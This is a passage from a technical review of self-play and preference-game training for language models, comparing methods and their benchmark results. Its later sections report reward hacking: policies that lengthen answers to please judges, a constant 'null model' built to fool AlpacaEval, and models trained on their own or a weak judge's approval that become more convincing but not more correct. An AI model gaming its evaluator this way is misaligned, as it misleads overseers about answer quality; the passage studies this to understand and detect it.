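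Wu and colleagues' results, however, contradict this explanation. With Mistral-7B, iterative IPO did worse than iterative DPO. After three rounds, the LC win rate was 20.1% for IPO, 22.3% for DPO and 28.5% for SPPO. They also evaluated a public model that Snorkel AI had trained with iterative DPO, using the same starting model, prompts and preference model, and it scored 26.4%. SPPO's lead over iterative DPO is therefore 6.2 or 2.1 points, depending on who trained the DPO model.

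Tuning could account for much of the measured gains. Tsai and colleagues searched only briefly for a learning rate in their SPPO and online DPO runs, which ended slightly below the untrained Llama model, and they draw no conclusions about either method. In Nan and colleagues' experiments, changing the step size and regularization moved INPO's length-controlled win rate by 19 points, more than its lead over iterative DPO.

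Nan and colleagues also compared their method, Direct ENPO, with XPO, an online form of DPO with its own exploration strategy. All methods used the same prompts, number of rounds and reward model, but different amounts of compute. Direct ENPO's improvements over the other methods were much larger than the variation between three random seeds. The repeated runs make this comparison more reliable than most, although the feedback again came from a reward model.

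Other recent results suggest that large gains do not require the game formulation. Lanchantin and colleagues achieved even larger gains on AlpacaEval with only the DPO loss, fresh samples and an ordinary reward model, though they used a different version of the GPT-4 judge. COMAL's advantage over iterative IPO disappeared on AlpacaEval with Qwen. None of these studies compares a Nash-style method with online reinforcement learning under the same judge and compute budget.

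Some of the gain is available without training. Wu and colleagues had the original Mistral model write 16 answers to each prompt and let PairRM choose the best. This raised the LC win rate from 17.1% to 22.5%, nearly half the gain from three rounds of SPPO. The trained model gets the larger gain while writing only one answer per prompt. Choosing among 16 answers from the trained model raised its score again, to 32.1%.

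### Do other skills suffer?

Training can improve a model's open-ended answers while making it worse at other tasks, most clearly grade-school mathematics. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of word problems, before and after training.

| Training | Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNO, three rounds | Orca-2.5 | 63.5% | 54.2% |
| SPIN, three rounds | Orca-2.5 | 63.5% | 44.8% |
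| SPPO | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 41.9% | 42.7% |
| Iterative DPO | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 41.9% | 32.3% |
| SPPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.9% | 74.9% |
| INPO | Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 73.4% | 80.8% |
| Iterative DPO | Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 73.4% | 81.3% |

In the DNO run, the average over the six tests of the Open LLM Leaderboard rose from 65.2% to 67.5%, while the mathematics score fell by 9.3 points. An 11.7-point gain on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, offset that loss in the average. Rosset and colleagues had said that DNO should not worsen performance on reasoning tasks.

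Preference training does not always reduce mathematics scores. INPO and iterative DPO each improved mathematics by more than 7 points over the fine-tuned Llama model. With Mistral, iterative DPO lost almost 10 points, while SPPO lost none. SPPO's loss function keeps the preferred answer's probability from falling, which may protect existing skills, but one run of each method is not enough to establish this.

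In the larger DNO run, the AlpacaEval score tripled, but the MT-Bench score rose only from 6.88 to 6.97, after peaking at 7.42 in the second round. The score for the first turn fell from 7.72 to 7.28. Three epochs of ordinary fine-tuning, with no preference training, gave 7.13. Tsai and colleagues did not test their models on any other benchmark, so it is unknown whether the training made them worse at mathematics.

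### How far can AlpacaEval be trusted?

Both DNO studies used one model as teacher, rater, benchmark judge and opponent. If GPT-4o gives higher ratings to text that resembles its own, a student that learns to sound like GPT-4o will score well even if its answers are no more useful. In Tsai and colleagues' runs, a GPT-4o response was preferred in 23% to 67% of each round's new pairs, so the student had many chances to learn GPT-4o's style.

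Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much a judge favors student models trained on a related model's data, a problem they call preference leakage. Tsai and colleagues report that the average leakage score was about 24% when the judge had produced the data itself, and about 3% to 9% when the judge and the producer only belonged to the same family. These figures come from other experiments, so they can't be directly subtracted from DNO's gains. But they make the gold-response result harder to interpret, because a GPT-4o judge is most likely to favor GPT-4o's own writing.

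Leakage of this kind cannot explain all the gains from these methods. SPPO and INPO used no GPT-4 answers or ratings in their training rounds, yet GPT-4-Turbo preferred the trained models far more often than the original ones.

A high score is weak evidence of quality. Zheng and colleagues (2025) built a "null model" that ignores the prompt and always returns the same text, designed to mislead the judge. Its LC win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 86.5%, higher than that of any trained model in the tables above. The judge can therefore be badly wrong even with the length adjustment, though nothing suggests that models trained with DNO, SPPO or INPO learned to mislead it this way.

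Length is the more immediate concern. In Tsai and colleagues' run, Mistral's answers grew more than fivefold, from 1,375 to 7,506 characters. One possible cause is the DPO loss, which a policy can reduce by making its answers longer. Imitation of the teacher cannot be the cause, because the gold responses averaged fewer than 1,500 characters in every round. The rubric did not call for long answers either, since it reserves its two highest scores for succinct ones.

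Rosset and colleagues also saw answers lengthen in 2024. Their policy's average answer to a training prompt grew from 162 to 671 words after the first round, then shrank to 361. They suspected that the policy had learned to exploit the judge, which is known as reward hacking, and regarded the spike as wasted computation. SPPO's answers grew less sharply, from 1,676 to 2,163 characters with Mistral, while iterative IPO's reached 2,760. When Wu and colleagues used PairRM as the judge, the final IPO model beat the final SPPO model, which they attribute to PairRM's bias toward longer answers. If they are right, the IPO model did better in the game defined by the training judge even though it was the worse model.

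The LC win rate is meant to correct for this, and its rankings of models correlate at 0.98 with those of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers. That correlation was measured with the standard judge and opponent, not with GPT-4o in both roles. The regression also has to estimate the win rate at equal length, and few comparisons can check that estimate if nearly all of a model's answers are several times longer than its opponent's. About 5% of the final Llama model's answers also reached or came close to the 4,096-token limit, and some were cut off there.

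Tsai and colleagues consider four additions to their study the most important: a judge from outside the GPT family, a second benchmark, comparisons at matched length, and a check on other skills. They did not ask people to compare the answers. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4 instead of human judges because human evaluation is hard to scale and reproduce.

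## Can a model improve with no outside judge?

Two kinds of method avoid the separate judge that DNO and SPPO rely on. SPIN (Self-Play Fine-Tuning) always counts a demonstration as better than the model's own response, while self-rewarding models rate their own responses.

### When the demonstration always wins

SPIN starts from a model fine-tuned on demonstrations. For each prompt x, the dataset contains a demonstration y, and the current policy π_t writes a response y′. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, train the next policy by minimizing

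L_SPIN = −E log σ( λ log( π(y | x) / π_t(y | x) ) − λ log( π(y′ | x) / π_t(y′ | x) ) ).

This is the DPO loss with λ in place of β, the demonstration as the preferred response, and the current policy as the reference. After each round, the new policy generates the next set of losing responses.

Training stops when the policy matches the demonstrations. Let p be the distribution they come from. If π_t already equals p, then y and y′ have the same distribution, and the expression inside σ averages zero whatever the new policy is. Because −log σ is convex, the average loss is at least −log σ(0) = log 2. The unchanged policy has exactly this loss, so no other policy can improve on it. If π_t differs from p, replacing it with p changes the loss by about

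−(λ/2) [ KL(p ‖ π_t) + KL(π_t ‖ p) ]

when λ is small. This change is negative, so π_t is not the minimum and training continues.

The proof doesn't guarantee that training gets there. Chen and colleagues show that the exact minimum of the loss is

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−1/λ) · p(y)^(1/λ).

Suppose the demonstrations give answer A 80% of the time and the policy gives it 50% of the time. After one exact update, the policy gives A 57% of the time if λ = 5, 80% if λ = 1 and 99.9999% if λ = 0.1. With λ = 0.1, the next update would make A almost impossible. Exact updates converge only if λ is greater than ½. Chen and colleagues used λ = 0.1 until the last round, when they raised it to 5. In the earlier rounds, the policy presumably avoided overshooting because training stopped well short of the exact minimum.

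SPIN stops improving the policy once it matches the demonstrations, so their quality also limits the model's, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. If 10% of the demonstrations contain a mistake, a policy that matches them makes the same mistakes equally often. If the model writes something better than the demonstration, SPIN still trains against it. SPIN chooses the winner by who wrote the response, not by its content, so it has no preference function in the sense used for the Nash game. Like ordinary fine-tuning, it trains the model to imitate p. In Rosset and colleagues' tests, letting the policy's own responses win when they were better gave higher AlpacaEval scores.

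SPIN can still improve a model that ordinary fine-tuning no longer helps. Chen and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter model based on Mistral and used 50,000 of the prompts it had been fine-tuned on. One more epoch of ordinary fine-tuning lowered its average score on the Open LLM Leaderboard from 58.1 to 57.2, while one round of SPIN raised it to 60.8 and four rounds raised it to 63.2. A plausible reason is that SPIN directly lowers the probability of the model's own typical mistakes, while ordinary fine-tuning does so only indirectly.

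The demonstrations that Chen and colleagues describe as human data came from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues generated with OpenAI's Turbo models. The experiment therefore used no judge, but the model still learned from the output of outside models.

### When the model scores its own answers

A model that judges its own responses doesn't need a demonstration for every prompt, and its own good responses can be the preferred ones. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested this with Llama 2 70B in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They first fine-tuned the model on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. An earlier version of the model wrote the judging examples, and they kept only those whose scores ranked the responses in the same order as human annotators had.

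Each round of self-judged training then has four steps:

1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The current model writes four responses to each prompt.
3. The same model scores each response three times on a scale from 0 to 5, and the scores are averaged.
4. The responses with the highest and lowest averages form a pair for DPO, unless they tie.

The first round produced 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. The table shows the raw AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate against GPT-4-Turbo and how often the model ranked two responses the same way human annotators did.

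| Training | Win rate | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written answers only | – | 65.1% |
| Human-written answers and judging examples | 9.9% | 78.7% |
| One round of self-judged training | 15.4% | 80.4% |
| Two rounds of self-judged training | 20.4% | 81.7% |

The win rate doubled, and the model became a slightly better judge even though the self-judged rounds contained no new examples of judging. Yuan and colleagues suggest that judging is a form of instruction following and improves along with it. But most of the improvement in judging came earlier, from the examples selected with human rankings. Those examples added 13.6 points, compared with 3.0 from the two self-judged rounds combined. Another measure, the share of responses with a perfect score that humans had also ranked first, fell slightly in the second round, from 44.3% to 43.2%.

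The answers also became 2.3 times as long over the two rounds, and the win rates are not adjusted for length. Yuan and colleagues compared some answers themselves without knowing which model had written them. They agreed with GPT-4 that the later models were better, but they checked only 50 prompts. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.3% to 57.7%.

The procedure still used an outside judge, since in each round the team had Claude 2 compare saved versions of the model on 253 validation prompts to decide when to stop. The model's agreement with humans also depended on the wording of its judging instructions. Before any training on judging examples, it agreed with them 65.1% of the time when it added up points for separate qualities, but only 26.6% of the time when it chose from a list of quality levels.

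### Training the judge as well

If the judge stays the same while the responses improve, its scores may stop distinguishing good responses from better ones. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) therefore gives the model a third role as meta-judge, in which it compares its own judgements.

The model writes seven responses to each prompt and judges each one 11 times. The average scores determine which responses form a DPO training pair, with a preference for shorter responses when the scores are close. To train judging, the method selects the response whose 11 scores vary most. The meta-judge compares the judgements of that response two at a time, in both orders, and the best and worst judgements form another DPO pair.

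The team trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four rounds of 5,000 prompts each, but trained its judging skill only in the first two. They also ran Self-Rewarding from the same starting model with the same kind of length control. That starting model had already learned from the human-ranked judging examples, which raised its length-controlled (LC) win rate from 22.9% to 25.5%.

| Round | Self-Rewarding, AlpacaEval LC | Meta-Rewarding, AlpacaEval LC | Self-Rewarding, Arena-Hard | Meta-Rewarding, Arena-Hard |
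|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.5% | 25.5% | 24.2% | 24.2% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% | 23.2% | 25.1% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% | 26.3% | 27.4% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% | 28.2% | 27.6% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% | 27.3% | 29.1% |

The final LC win rate of 39.4% is close to the 38.8% that SPPO reached from the same original model with an outside preference model. Average answer length stayed at about 2,000 characters, so the gain does not come from longer answers. An outside judge isn't always better. When the team replaced the model's own scores with those of Starling-RM-34B, a much larger reward model, the first round reached only 24.6%. They suspect that Starling scored long answers too highly.

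The evidence that better judging explains Meta-Rewarding's lead is weaker. On 170 pairs of responses, the final Meta-Rewarding model agreed with GPT-4 57.4% of the time and the final Self-Rewarding model 53.0%. The standard error of each figure is almost four points, and the original Llama model scored 56.0%. When each model picked its own best and worst of seven responses, GPT-4 agreed with the two models about equally often (64.5% and 64.4%). Meta-Rewarding also used a stronger preference for short answers than Self-Rewarding in the final round, which could account for part of its lead.

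The meta-judge also developed biases. When two judgements gave different scores, it chose the higher score 63% of the time before training and 98% after one round. When the scores were equal, its preference for the judgement shown first rose from 48% to 88%. The judge therefore learned to give higher scores, and its average rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports that agreement with human rankings improved at first, but the gain did not last in later rounds.

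### What happens when the payoffs move?

The theory of the preference game assumes that the preference function P never changes. In self-judged training, the judge in round t is the current model, so each update to the model also changes the preference function P_t used to judge its responses.

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B, and the policy gives each half the time. In round 1 the judge prefers A with probability 0.7. With η = 0.1, soft policy iteration raises the share of A to 88%, and the new policy beats the old one in 57.6% of comparisons. But suppose the update also changes the judge, which now prefers B with probability 0.7. Under the new judge, the round 1 policy wins only 42.4% of comparisons with the original policy, and the second update returns the policy to the original even split. Each update improved the policy according to the judge used in that round.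 Neither judge had cyclic preferences, since a cycle needs at least three responses.

The regret bound still holds, in a weaker sense, when the preference function changes between rounds. Soft policy iteration has low regret even if the rewards change arbitrarily, so for any fixed policy π, the average of P_t(π ≻ π_t) cannot be far above one half after many rounds. This average is the win rate of π against the average policy only if the preference function stays the same. Otherwise, it combines results from different preference functions and is not a win rate in any single game.

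Part of the guarantee still holds if the judge's preferences stabilize. Let Δ be the average, over all rounds, of the largest difference between that round's preference probabilities and the final judge's. Under the final judge, the average policy's exploitability is at most the original bound plus Δ. But this only shows that the policy is hard to beat under the final judge, which may have become worse during training. Proofs of last-iterate convergence fail for a similar reason, because they rely on the distance to one fixed equilibrium, and the equilibrium may move when the judge changes.

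Azarafrooz and Faal (2024), in *Language Alignment via Nash-learning and Adaptive feedback*, put self-evaluation directly into the game. Their method, LANA, trains two copies of a model. Each copy writes two responses to a prompt, and the other copy picks the better one. If player i wrote the responses, it minimizes

log( π_j(y_w | x) / π_i(y_l | x) ),

where π_j is the other player's policy, y_w is the preferred response and y_l is the rejected one. The idea is that the preferred response stands in for a stronger opponent's answer and the rejected one for player i's own. But only player i's weights change in this step, so π_j acts as a constant, and minimizing this loss makes the rejected response more likely. That is the opposite of the method's aim, so the published formula may contain an error.

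Azarafrooz and Faal acknowledge that the preference between the same two responses can change as training continues. They derive a bound and conclude from it that the method converges on average, but not that the last policy converges. The bound includes the distance between the equilibrium and the "improved opponent", meaning the source of the preferred responses. Their argument doesn't guarantee that this distance is small. If the judge regularly picks the wrong response, the policy may end up as far from the equilibrium as the improved opponent is.

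The experiments are inconclusive. The length-controlled win rate of Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, rose from 20.8% to 22.5% after training on 3,000 prompts. The reported standard errors are about 1.2 points, so the gain could be due to chance. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2B hardly improved. Azarafrooz and Faal suspect that weaker models' judgments are too noisy for them to learn from.

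### Sharpening towards what the model already believes

Self-judgement cannot add facts that are missing from the model. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) propose in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that it instead makes existing knowledge easier to use. A model may recognize a good response more reliably than it writes one, just as checking a solution can be easier than finding it. Training can then shift probability towards the responses the model rates highly, which Huang and colleagues call sharpening.

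Their theorems use the simplest possible self-reward, the log-probability that the original model gives to a response. Maximizing this reward with a KL penalty weighted β gives

π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x)^(1+1/β).

The exponent is greater than one, so likely responses become more likely and unlikely ones become less likely, but their order by probability stays the same. As β approaches zero, the policy gets closer to always giving the response that was most likely at the start.

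When asked "What is the capital of Australia?", a model might answer Canberra 50% of the time, Sydney 40% and Melbourne 10%. In a second case, it answers Sydney 50% of the time, Canberra 40% and Melbourne 10%. The table shows the results of applying the update three times in each case with β = 0.5, using the latest policy as the new base each time.

| Rounds | Canberra, when it starts ahead | Canberra, when Sydney starts ahead | 1 / probability of the top answer, in both cases |
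|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 40.0% | 2.00 |
| 1 | 65.8% | 33.7% | 1.52 |
| 2 | 88.2% | 11.8% | 1.13 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 1.00 |

The model becomes equally certain in both cases, but in one of them its answer is wrong. If a test contained one question of each kind, expected accuracy would rise from 45% to 49.7% after the first round and to 50% after the second. Sharpening therefore raises average accuracy when the model's most likely answer is right more often than a random sample from the model. It also removes the correct answers the model occasionally gave to questions it mostly got wrong.

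No training is needed for a one-word answer, because a developer can select the most likely word. For long responses, choosing the most likely token at each step may miss the most likely response overall, which can be very hard to find. Huang and colleagues prove that choosing token by token finds that response once the model gives it a probability above one half.

The first test of the idea involved no training and covered seven models and six tasks. Each model wrote 50 responses to each question and kept the one with the highest self-reward. This often gave more accurate answers than choosing the most likely token at each step. With Phi-3.5-Mini on a set of mathematics problems, correct responses had noticeably higher probabilities than incorrect ones, which is the condition for sharpening to help. Fine-tuning some of the models on their selected responses also improved them, so training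 can preserve part of the gain.

The number of samples needed for sharpening by sampling depends on coverage, which is the average over prompts of one divided by the probability of the most likely response. If that response has a probability of 1%, a model needs about 100 samples to produce it once. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples must grow in proportion to coverage. Training that deliberately explores unfamiliar responses can sometimes avoid this limit.

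### What does the theory of repeated self-rewarding prove?

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, extend this analysis to many rounds. The reward in round t is log π_t(y | x), the current model's own log-probability, and each round trains on n pairs of new responses. They call the coverage quantity the policy condition number:

κ_t = E[ 1 / π_t(y_t\* | x) ],

where y_t\* is the current policy's most likely response and the average is over prompts. The last column of the Canberra table shows this number for a single prompt. For long responses it can be very large. If the most likely response has 100 tokens and each has a probability of 90%, the response has a probability of about 1 in 38,000.

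Their first result concerns a single round. It counts a prompt as a failure if the new policy gives its own most likely response a probability of at most one half. For some difficult problems, the share of failures is at least of order

√( κ₀ log |Π| / n ),

where |Π| is the number of policies the model can represent. A single round can therefore fail on a constant share of prompts if the starting policy spreads its probability widely and n is not much larger than κ₀ log |Π|.

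Repeated rounds are meant to remove this dependence on the starting policy. Fu and colleagues derive a contraction,

κ_T ≤ U + q^T (κ₀ − U),

where U is a limiting value and q is roughly 1/(1 + √(nc)). The constant c is the lowest probability that any policy from the start to round T gives to its most likely response on any prompt. With n = 10,000 and c = 0.01, q is about 1/11, so three rounds would reduce the excess over U by a factor of about 1,300.

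The main theorem uses this contraction to bound the share of prompts on which the final policy gives its most likely response a probability of 1 − δ or less. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the bound is of order

(1 / (γδ√n)) · [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ],

where γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely response and the runner-up. Four times as many pairs per round halve the bound, which is the 1/√n rate. The second term in the brackets shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, and Fu and colleagues conclude that self-rewarding overcomes a poor starting model.

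However, the definition of c undermines this conclusion. Since c covers the starting policy too, that policy gives its most likely response a probability of at least c on every prompt. So κ₀ is at most 1/c, and the second term is never larger than the first, even after one round. Further rounds can therefore at most halve the bound. The bound still depends on the quality of the starting policy, because a poor start makes c small and the first term large.

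The bound also measures only how much probability the final policy gives its most likely response, so a model that always answers "Sydney" satisfies it perfectly. Fu and colleagues say that the early rounds are not meant to fit an outside preference, but the theorem does not connect the later rounds to one either. With exact updates, repeated rounds do not change which response is most likely, and three rounds with β = 0.5 have the same effect as one round with a much smaller β.

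The theory also leaves out the judging step in Yuan and colleagues' method. Their model read each response and scored it against written criteria, and these scores can rank responses differently than log-probabilities do. For example, a model may usually answer "Sydney" but recognize the mistake when asked to check its answer. Fu and colleagues defend the simpler reward by citing Du and colleagues (2025), who found that log-probabilities can outperform trained reward models on reasoning tasks. This is evidence that the most likely response is often correct for particular models and tasks, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

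### How many rounds help?

The existing experiments are short, but several show smaller gains after the first few rounds. SPIN's average score rose by 2.7 points in the first round, then by 1.3, 0.9 and 0.2. In the Meta-Rewarding experiments, ordinary Self-Rewarding gained 4.5 points on AlpacaEval in the third round and only 0.6 in the fourth, while its Arena-Hard score fell slightly. Meta-Rewarding was still improving in the fourth round, the last.

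Fu and colleagues report that models usually improve early and then plateau, citing Yuan and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues (2025), among others. But Yuan and colleagues' results do not show a plateau. Their model's win rate rose by 5.4 points in the first self-judged round and 5.1 in the second, and they ran no third round. They expected the improvement to level off eventually and called for tests with more rounds and other models.

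SPIN slows down because its training signal disappears as the model approaches the demonstrations. Self-judged training could stall for at least two reasons. One is that scores cluster near the top of the scale. With the average score above 4.7 out of 5, many responses tie or differ only by noise, so the pairs carry little information. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* names this as a limitation and suggests a finer scale or direct comparisons between responses. The other reason is that sharpening has little left to improve after the early rounds. In the Canberra example, almost all of the gain in average accuracy came in the first round, and later rounds only made the model more certain.

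These explanations call for different remedies. A finer scale helps if the model can still tell which of two good responses is better. If it cannot, more precise scores will be no more accurate, and further progress requires outside information, such as human judgements or a program that checks answers. A developer could test which explanation applies by having people pick the better response in a sample of tied pairs and checking whether the model makes the same choices.

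Self-judgement has helped little in mathematics. Yuan and colleagues found smaller gains there than in writing or the humanities, and attribute this partly to having few mathematical prompts. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also describes earlier self-rewarding methods as performing poorly in mathematics. In its method, the model judges individual reasoning steps instead of whole solutions. This gives more precise feedback when a long solution contains a single error, provided the model can recognize the error.

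## What goes wrong when the judge is weaker than the model?

Every guarantee for the preference game is about win rates under the judge's preferences. If the judge makes mistakes, a policy can raise its win rate while its answers get worse. Let P be the preferences the developer cares about, such as those of careful experts, and let P_J be the judge's. A judge can differ from the experts by making random errors, by failing to distinguish between good answers, or by consistently favoring the wrong kind of answer, and each of these affects training differently.

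### Random errors slow training

Suppose the judge names the wrong winner with probability q, whatever the responses are. Then P_J = (1 − q)P + q(1 − P), which rearranges to

P_J(y ≻ y′) − ½ = (1 − 2q) [ P(y ≻ y′) − ½ ].

If the judge flips each preference with probability q, every preference's margin over 50% shrinks by the factor 1 − 2q. With q = 0.2, a true preference of 90% appears as 74%. As long as q is below one half, a policy wins at least half its comparisons under the judge's preferences P_J exactly when it does under the true preferences P, so the equilibrium of the unregularized game stays the same.

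Training slows down when the judge flips each preference at random with probability q. Soft policy iteration takes smaller steps, as if η were 1/(1 − 2q) times as large. In the regularized game, τ effectively grows by the same factor, which keeps the policy closer to the reference. Estimating the smaller margin also takes more comparisons, about 2.8 times as many at q = 0.2 and 25 times as many at q = 0.4.

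Errors do more damage when they are more common on some pairs than on others. If the judge flips fewer than half the verdicts on every pair, no majority reverses and a Condorcet winner is still the equilibrium, but the proportions in a cycle change. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.9, B beats C with 0.8 and C beats A with 0.7, and the judge flips a quarter of the verdicts between A and B only. The equilibrium then moves from 33% A, 22% B and 44% C to 43% A, 29% B and 29% C. If the experts judged the comparisons, an opponent who always answers A would beat the new mixture 56% of the time.

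### Indifference stops training

A judge may recognize bad answers but be unable to tell a good answer from an excellent one. Good and excellent answers then get the same self-play reward, and each update multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. If a policy starts with 70% bad, 28% good and 2% excellent answers, training can remove the bad ones, but it ends with 93% good and 7% excellent. The judge would rate this policy equal to one that always gives excellent answers, so further training would not improve it. If experts prefer an excellent answer to a good one 80% of the time, they would prefer the always-excellent policy's answer in 78% of comparisons.

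More comparisons do not help, since there is no margin to estimate. Small irrelevant preferences can also decide the outcome. Suppose the judge is indifferent to quality but picks the longer of two answers 51% of the time. With η = 0.1, an exact update would multiply the probability of long answers relative to short ones by about 1.1. With η = 0.001, the value Wu and colleagues used for SPPO, it would multiply that ratio by 22,000.

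### Bias moves the equilibrium

Consistent errors change which policy training aims for, though a limit on their size also limits the harm. Suppose P_J differs from P by at most ε on every pair of responses, and let π̂ be the equilibrium of the judge's game. By the judge's measure, π̂ wins at least half the time against any policy π. A win rate is an average over pairs, so replacing P_J with P changes it by at most ε:

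P(π̂ ≻ π) ≥ P_J(π̂ ≻ π) − ε ≥ ½ − ε.

If training stops at a policy with exploitability δ under the judge, the bound becomes ½ − ε − δ. No better bound is possible without further assumptions. For example, if experts prefer A to B with probability ½ + ε and the judge is indifferent between them, always answering B is an equilibrium of the judge's game, but experts prefer B to A with probability only ½ − ε.

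Likewise, in a single round, the improvement inequality guarantees real progress only if the gain the judge measures is larger than ε. In the worked cycle these gains were 2 to 8 percentage points, so an error of a few points could cancel them.

The bound ignores the direction of errors, although the most harmful ones are those that reverse a strong preference.

### A judge that prefers convincing mistakes

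Suppose 10% of a policy's answers to a question are wrong but convincing, and the rest are correct. Experts always prefer a correct answer to a wrong one, but the judge picks the wrong one 60% of the time. Against a correct answer, a wrong answer wins 60% of comparisons and another correct answer wins 50%. Against a wrong answer, another wrong answer wins 50% and a correct answer wins 40%. The reward for a wrong answer is therefore always 0.1 higher, whatever share of the policy's answers are wrong. With η = 0.1, each exact update multiplies the odds of a wrong answer by e^(0.1/0.1), or about 2.7.

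| Round | Wrong answers | Wins against previous policy, by the judge | Wins against previous policy, by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | – | – |
| 1 | 23% | 51.3% | 43.4% |
| 2 | 45% | 52.2% | 39.1% |
| 3 | 69% | 52.4% | 38.0% |
| 4 | 86% | 51.7% | 41.6% |

The judge rates every round as an improvement, but after four rounds 86% of the answers are wrong. The final policy beats the starting one in 57.6% of comparisons by the judge's measure, but in 12.1% by the experts' measure.

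A developer who tested this judge on early responses might have found it acceptable. The judge errs by 0.6 whenever a correct answer is compared with a wrong one, but only 18% of random pairs from the starting policy are of this kind, so its average error is 0.11. If only 1% of the starting answers had been wrong, the average error would have been 0.012. The bound depends on the largest error on any pair, which is 0.6 in both cases, so it guarantees nothing. Starting with fewer wrong answers only delays the failure. Even when 1% are wrong at the start, exact updates take five rounds to make most answers wrong.

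*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes such reward hacking as a distribution shift in which training moves the policy towards responses that the comparison data constrain only weakly. The accuracy bound of Hosseini and colleagues reflects the same problem, because it has to multiply an average error by coverage.

Testing the judge on the latest policy's responses may not reveal the problem either. Suppose the judge is right 90% of the time when two answers are both correct or both wrong and differ only in quality. Its overall accuracy would then be 81% at the start, 78% after four rounds, and close to 90% once nearly all the answers are wrong. A useful test has to compare new answers with old ones.

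A fixed reference policy limits the damage. In the regularized game with τ = 0.1 and the starting policy as the reference, 23% of answers are wrong at equilibrium, the same as after one round in the table. Methods that replace the reference every round have no such limit. The penalty for moving away from the reference also holds back good changes, because it applies whether or not the judge is right.

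### A model trained on its own approval

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026; not the Zhou on the EGPO team) measured this kind of failure in models that judged their own answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. In each round, Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and judged them without seeing the solutions. DPO then trained it on pairs of an accepted and a rejected answer to the same question. A program checked the final answers against the known solutions, but training did not use the results.

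After two rounds, the judge's approval rate on 1,319 test questions had risen from 72% to 94%, while accuracy had stayed near 20%. Zhou also scored the answers with a frozen copy of the original judge. On a subset of 128 questions, that copy's approval rate for wrong answers rose from 65% to 89%, so the answers had changed, not only the judge.

As a control, Zhou replaced the judge's verdict with a check for an exact match to the known solution and kept the rest of the method. The gap between approval and accuracy then changed by less than one percentage point, and accuracy rose by three points. Training on the judge's verdicts, rather than DPO itself, therefore caused the rise in approval.

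Other judges also accepted more of the wrong answers, although training had not used them:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |

The gap was much smaller when the model could reason step by step before answering. Accuracy before training was then 76% to 88%, and approval exceeded accuracy by only 9 to 13 points after training. If a is the accuracy, f the share of wrong answers accepted and m the share of correct answers rejected, then

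approval − accuracy = (1 − a)f − am.

The gap cannot exceed 1 − a, so it is small when the policy is accurate, even if the judge is unreliable. In one run with step-by-step reasoning, the gap was 9 points, but the judge accepted 54% of the wrong answers.

### Making the judge answer first

When told to recompute the solution, the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. This fell to 1.2% when Zhou made it write down its own answer before comparing, although the answer under review was visible in both cases. A judge that reaches its answer independently and accepts only a match can approve a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its rate of false approvals cannot exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% here.

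Zhou also trained the policy with a judge that solved each question without seeing the policy's answer. This judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the policy's accuracy stayed flat.

The fix depends on the judge being able to solve the problem. In the main experiment, the judge solved 93% of the questions, while the same model, used as the policy with its reasoning suppressed, answered about 20% correctly. A judge weaker than the policy lacks this advantage. In a programming test, Zhou had judges choose among 16 programs for each problem. Making the judge commit to a solution first reduced the gap between approval and test results from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased it from 59 to 64 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge.

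The evidence comes from a single-author preprint of July 2026. It mainly tests one task with reasoning suppressed, and it trains with DPO on accepted and rejected answers rather than on win rates from a preference game. With Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, approval rose significantly in only three of five runs. The flat accuracy is weak evidence on its own, because even training with the exact-match reward raised accuracy by only three points. The rise in mistakes accepted by the judge, and by other judges, is stronger evidence.

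### Does a stronger judge prevent this?

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested whether the problem depends on the judge's own ability or on how far it is ahead of the policy. Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 policies on GSM8K with a frozen judge's approval as the reward, using GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that scores each answer relative to others to the same question. The table shows the smaller policy, with 0.5 billion parameters, after 150 steps. The second column gives the judge's initial AUC, the probability that it scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one.

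| Judge | AUC | Answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.74 | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.76 | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.76 | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.83 | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.84 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
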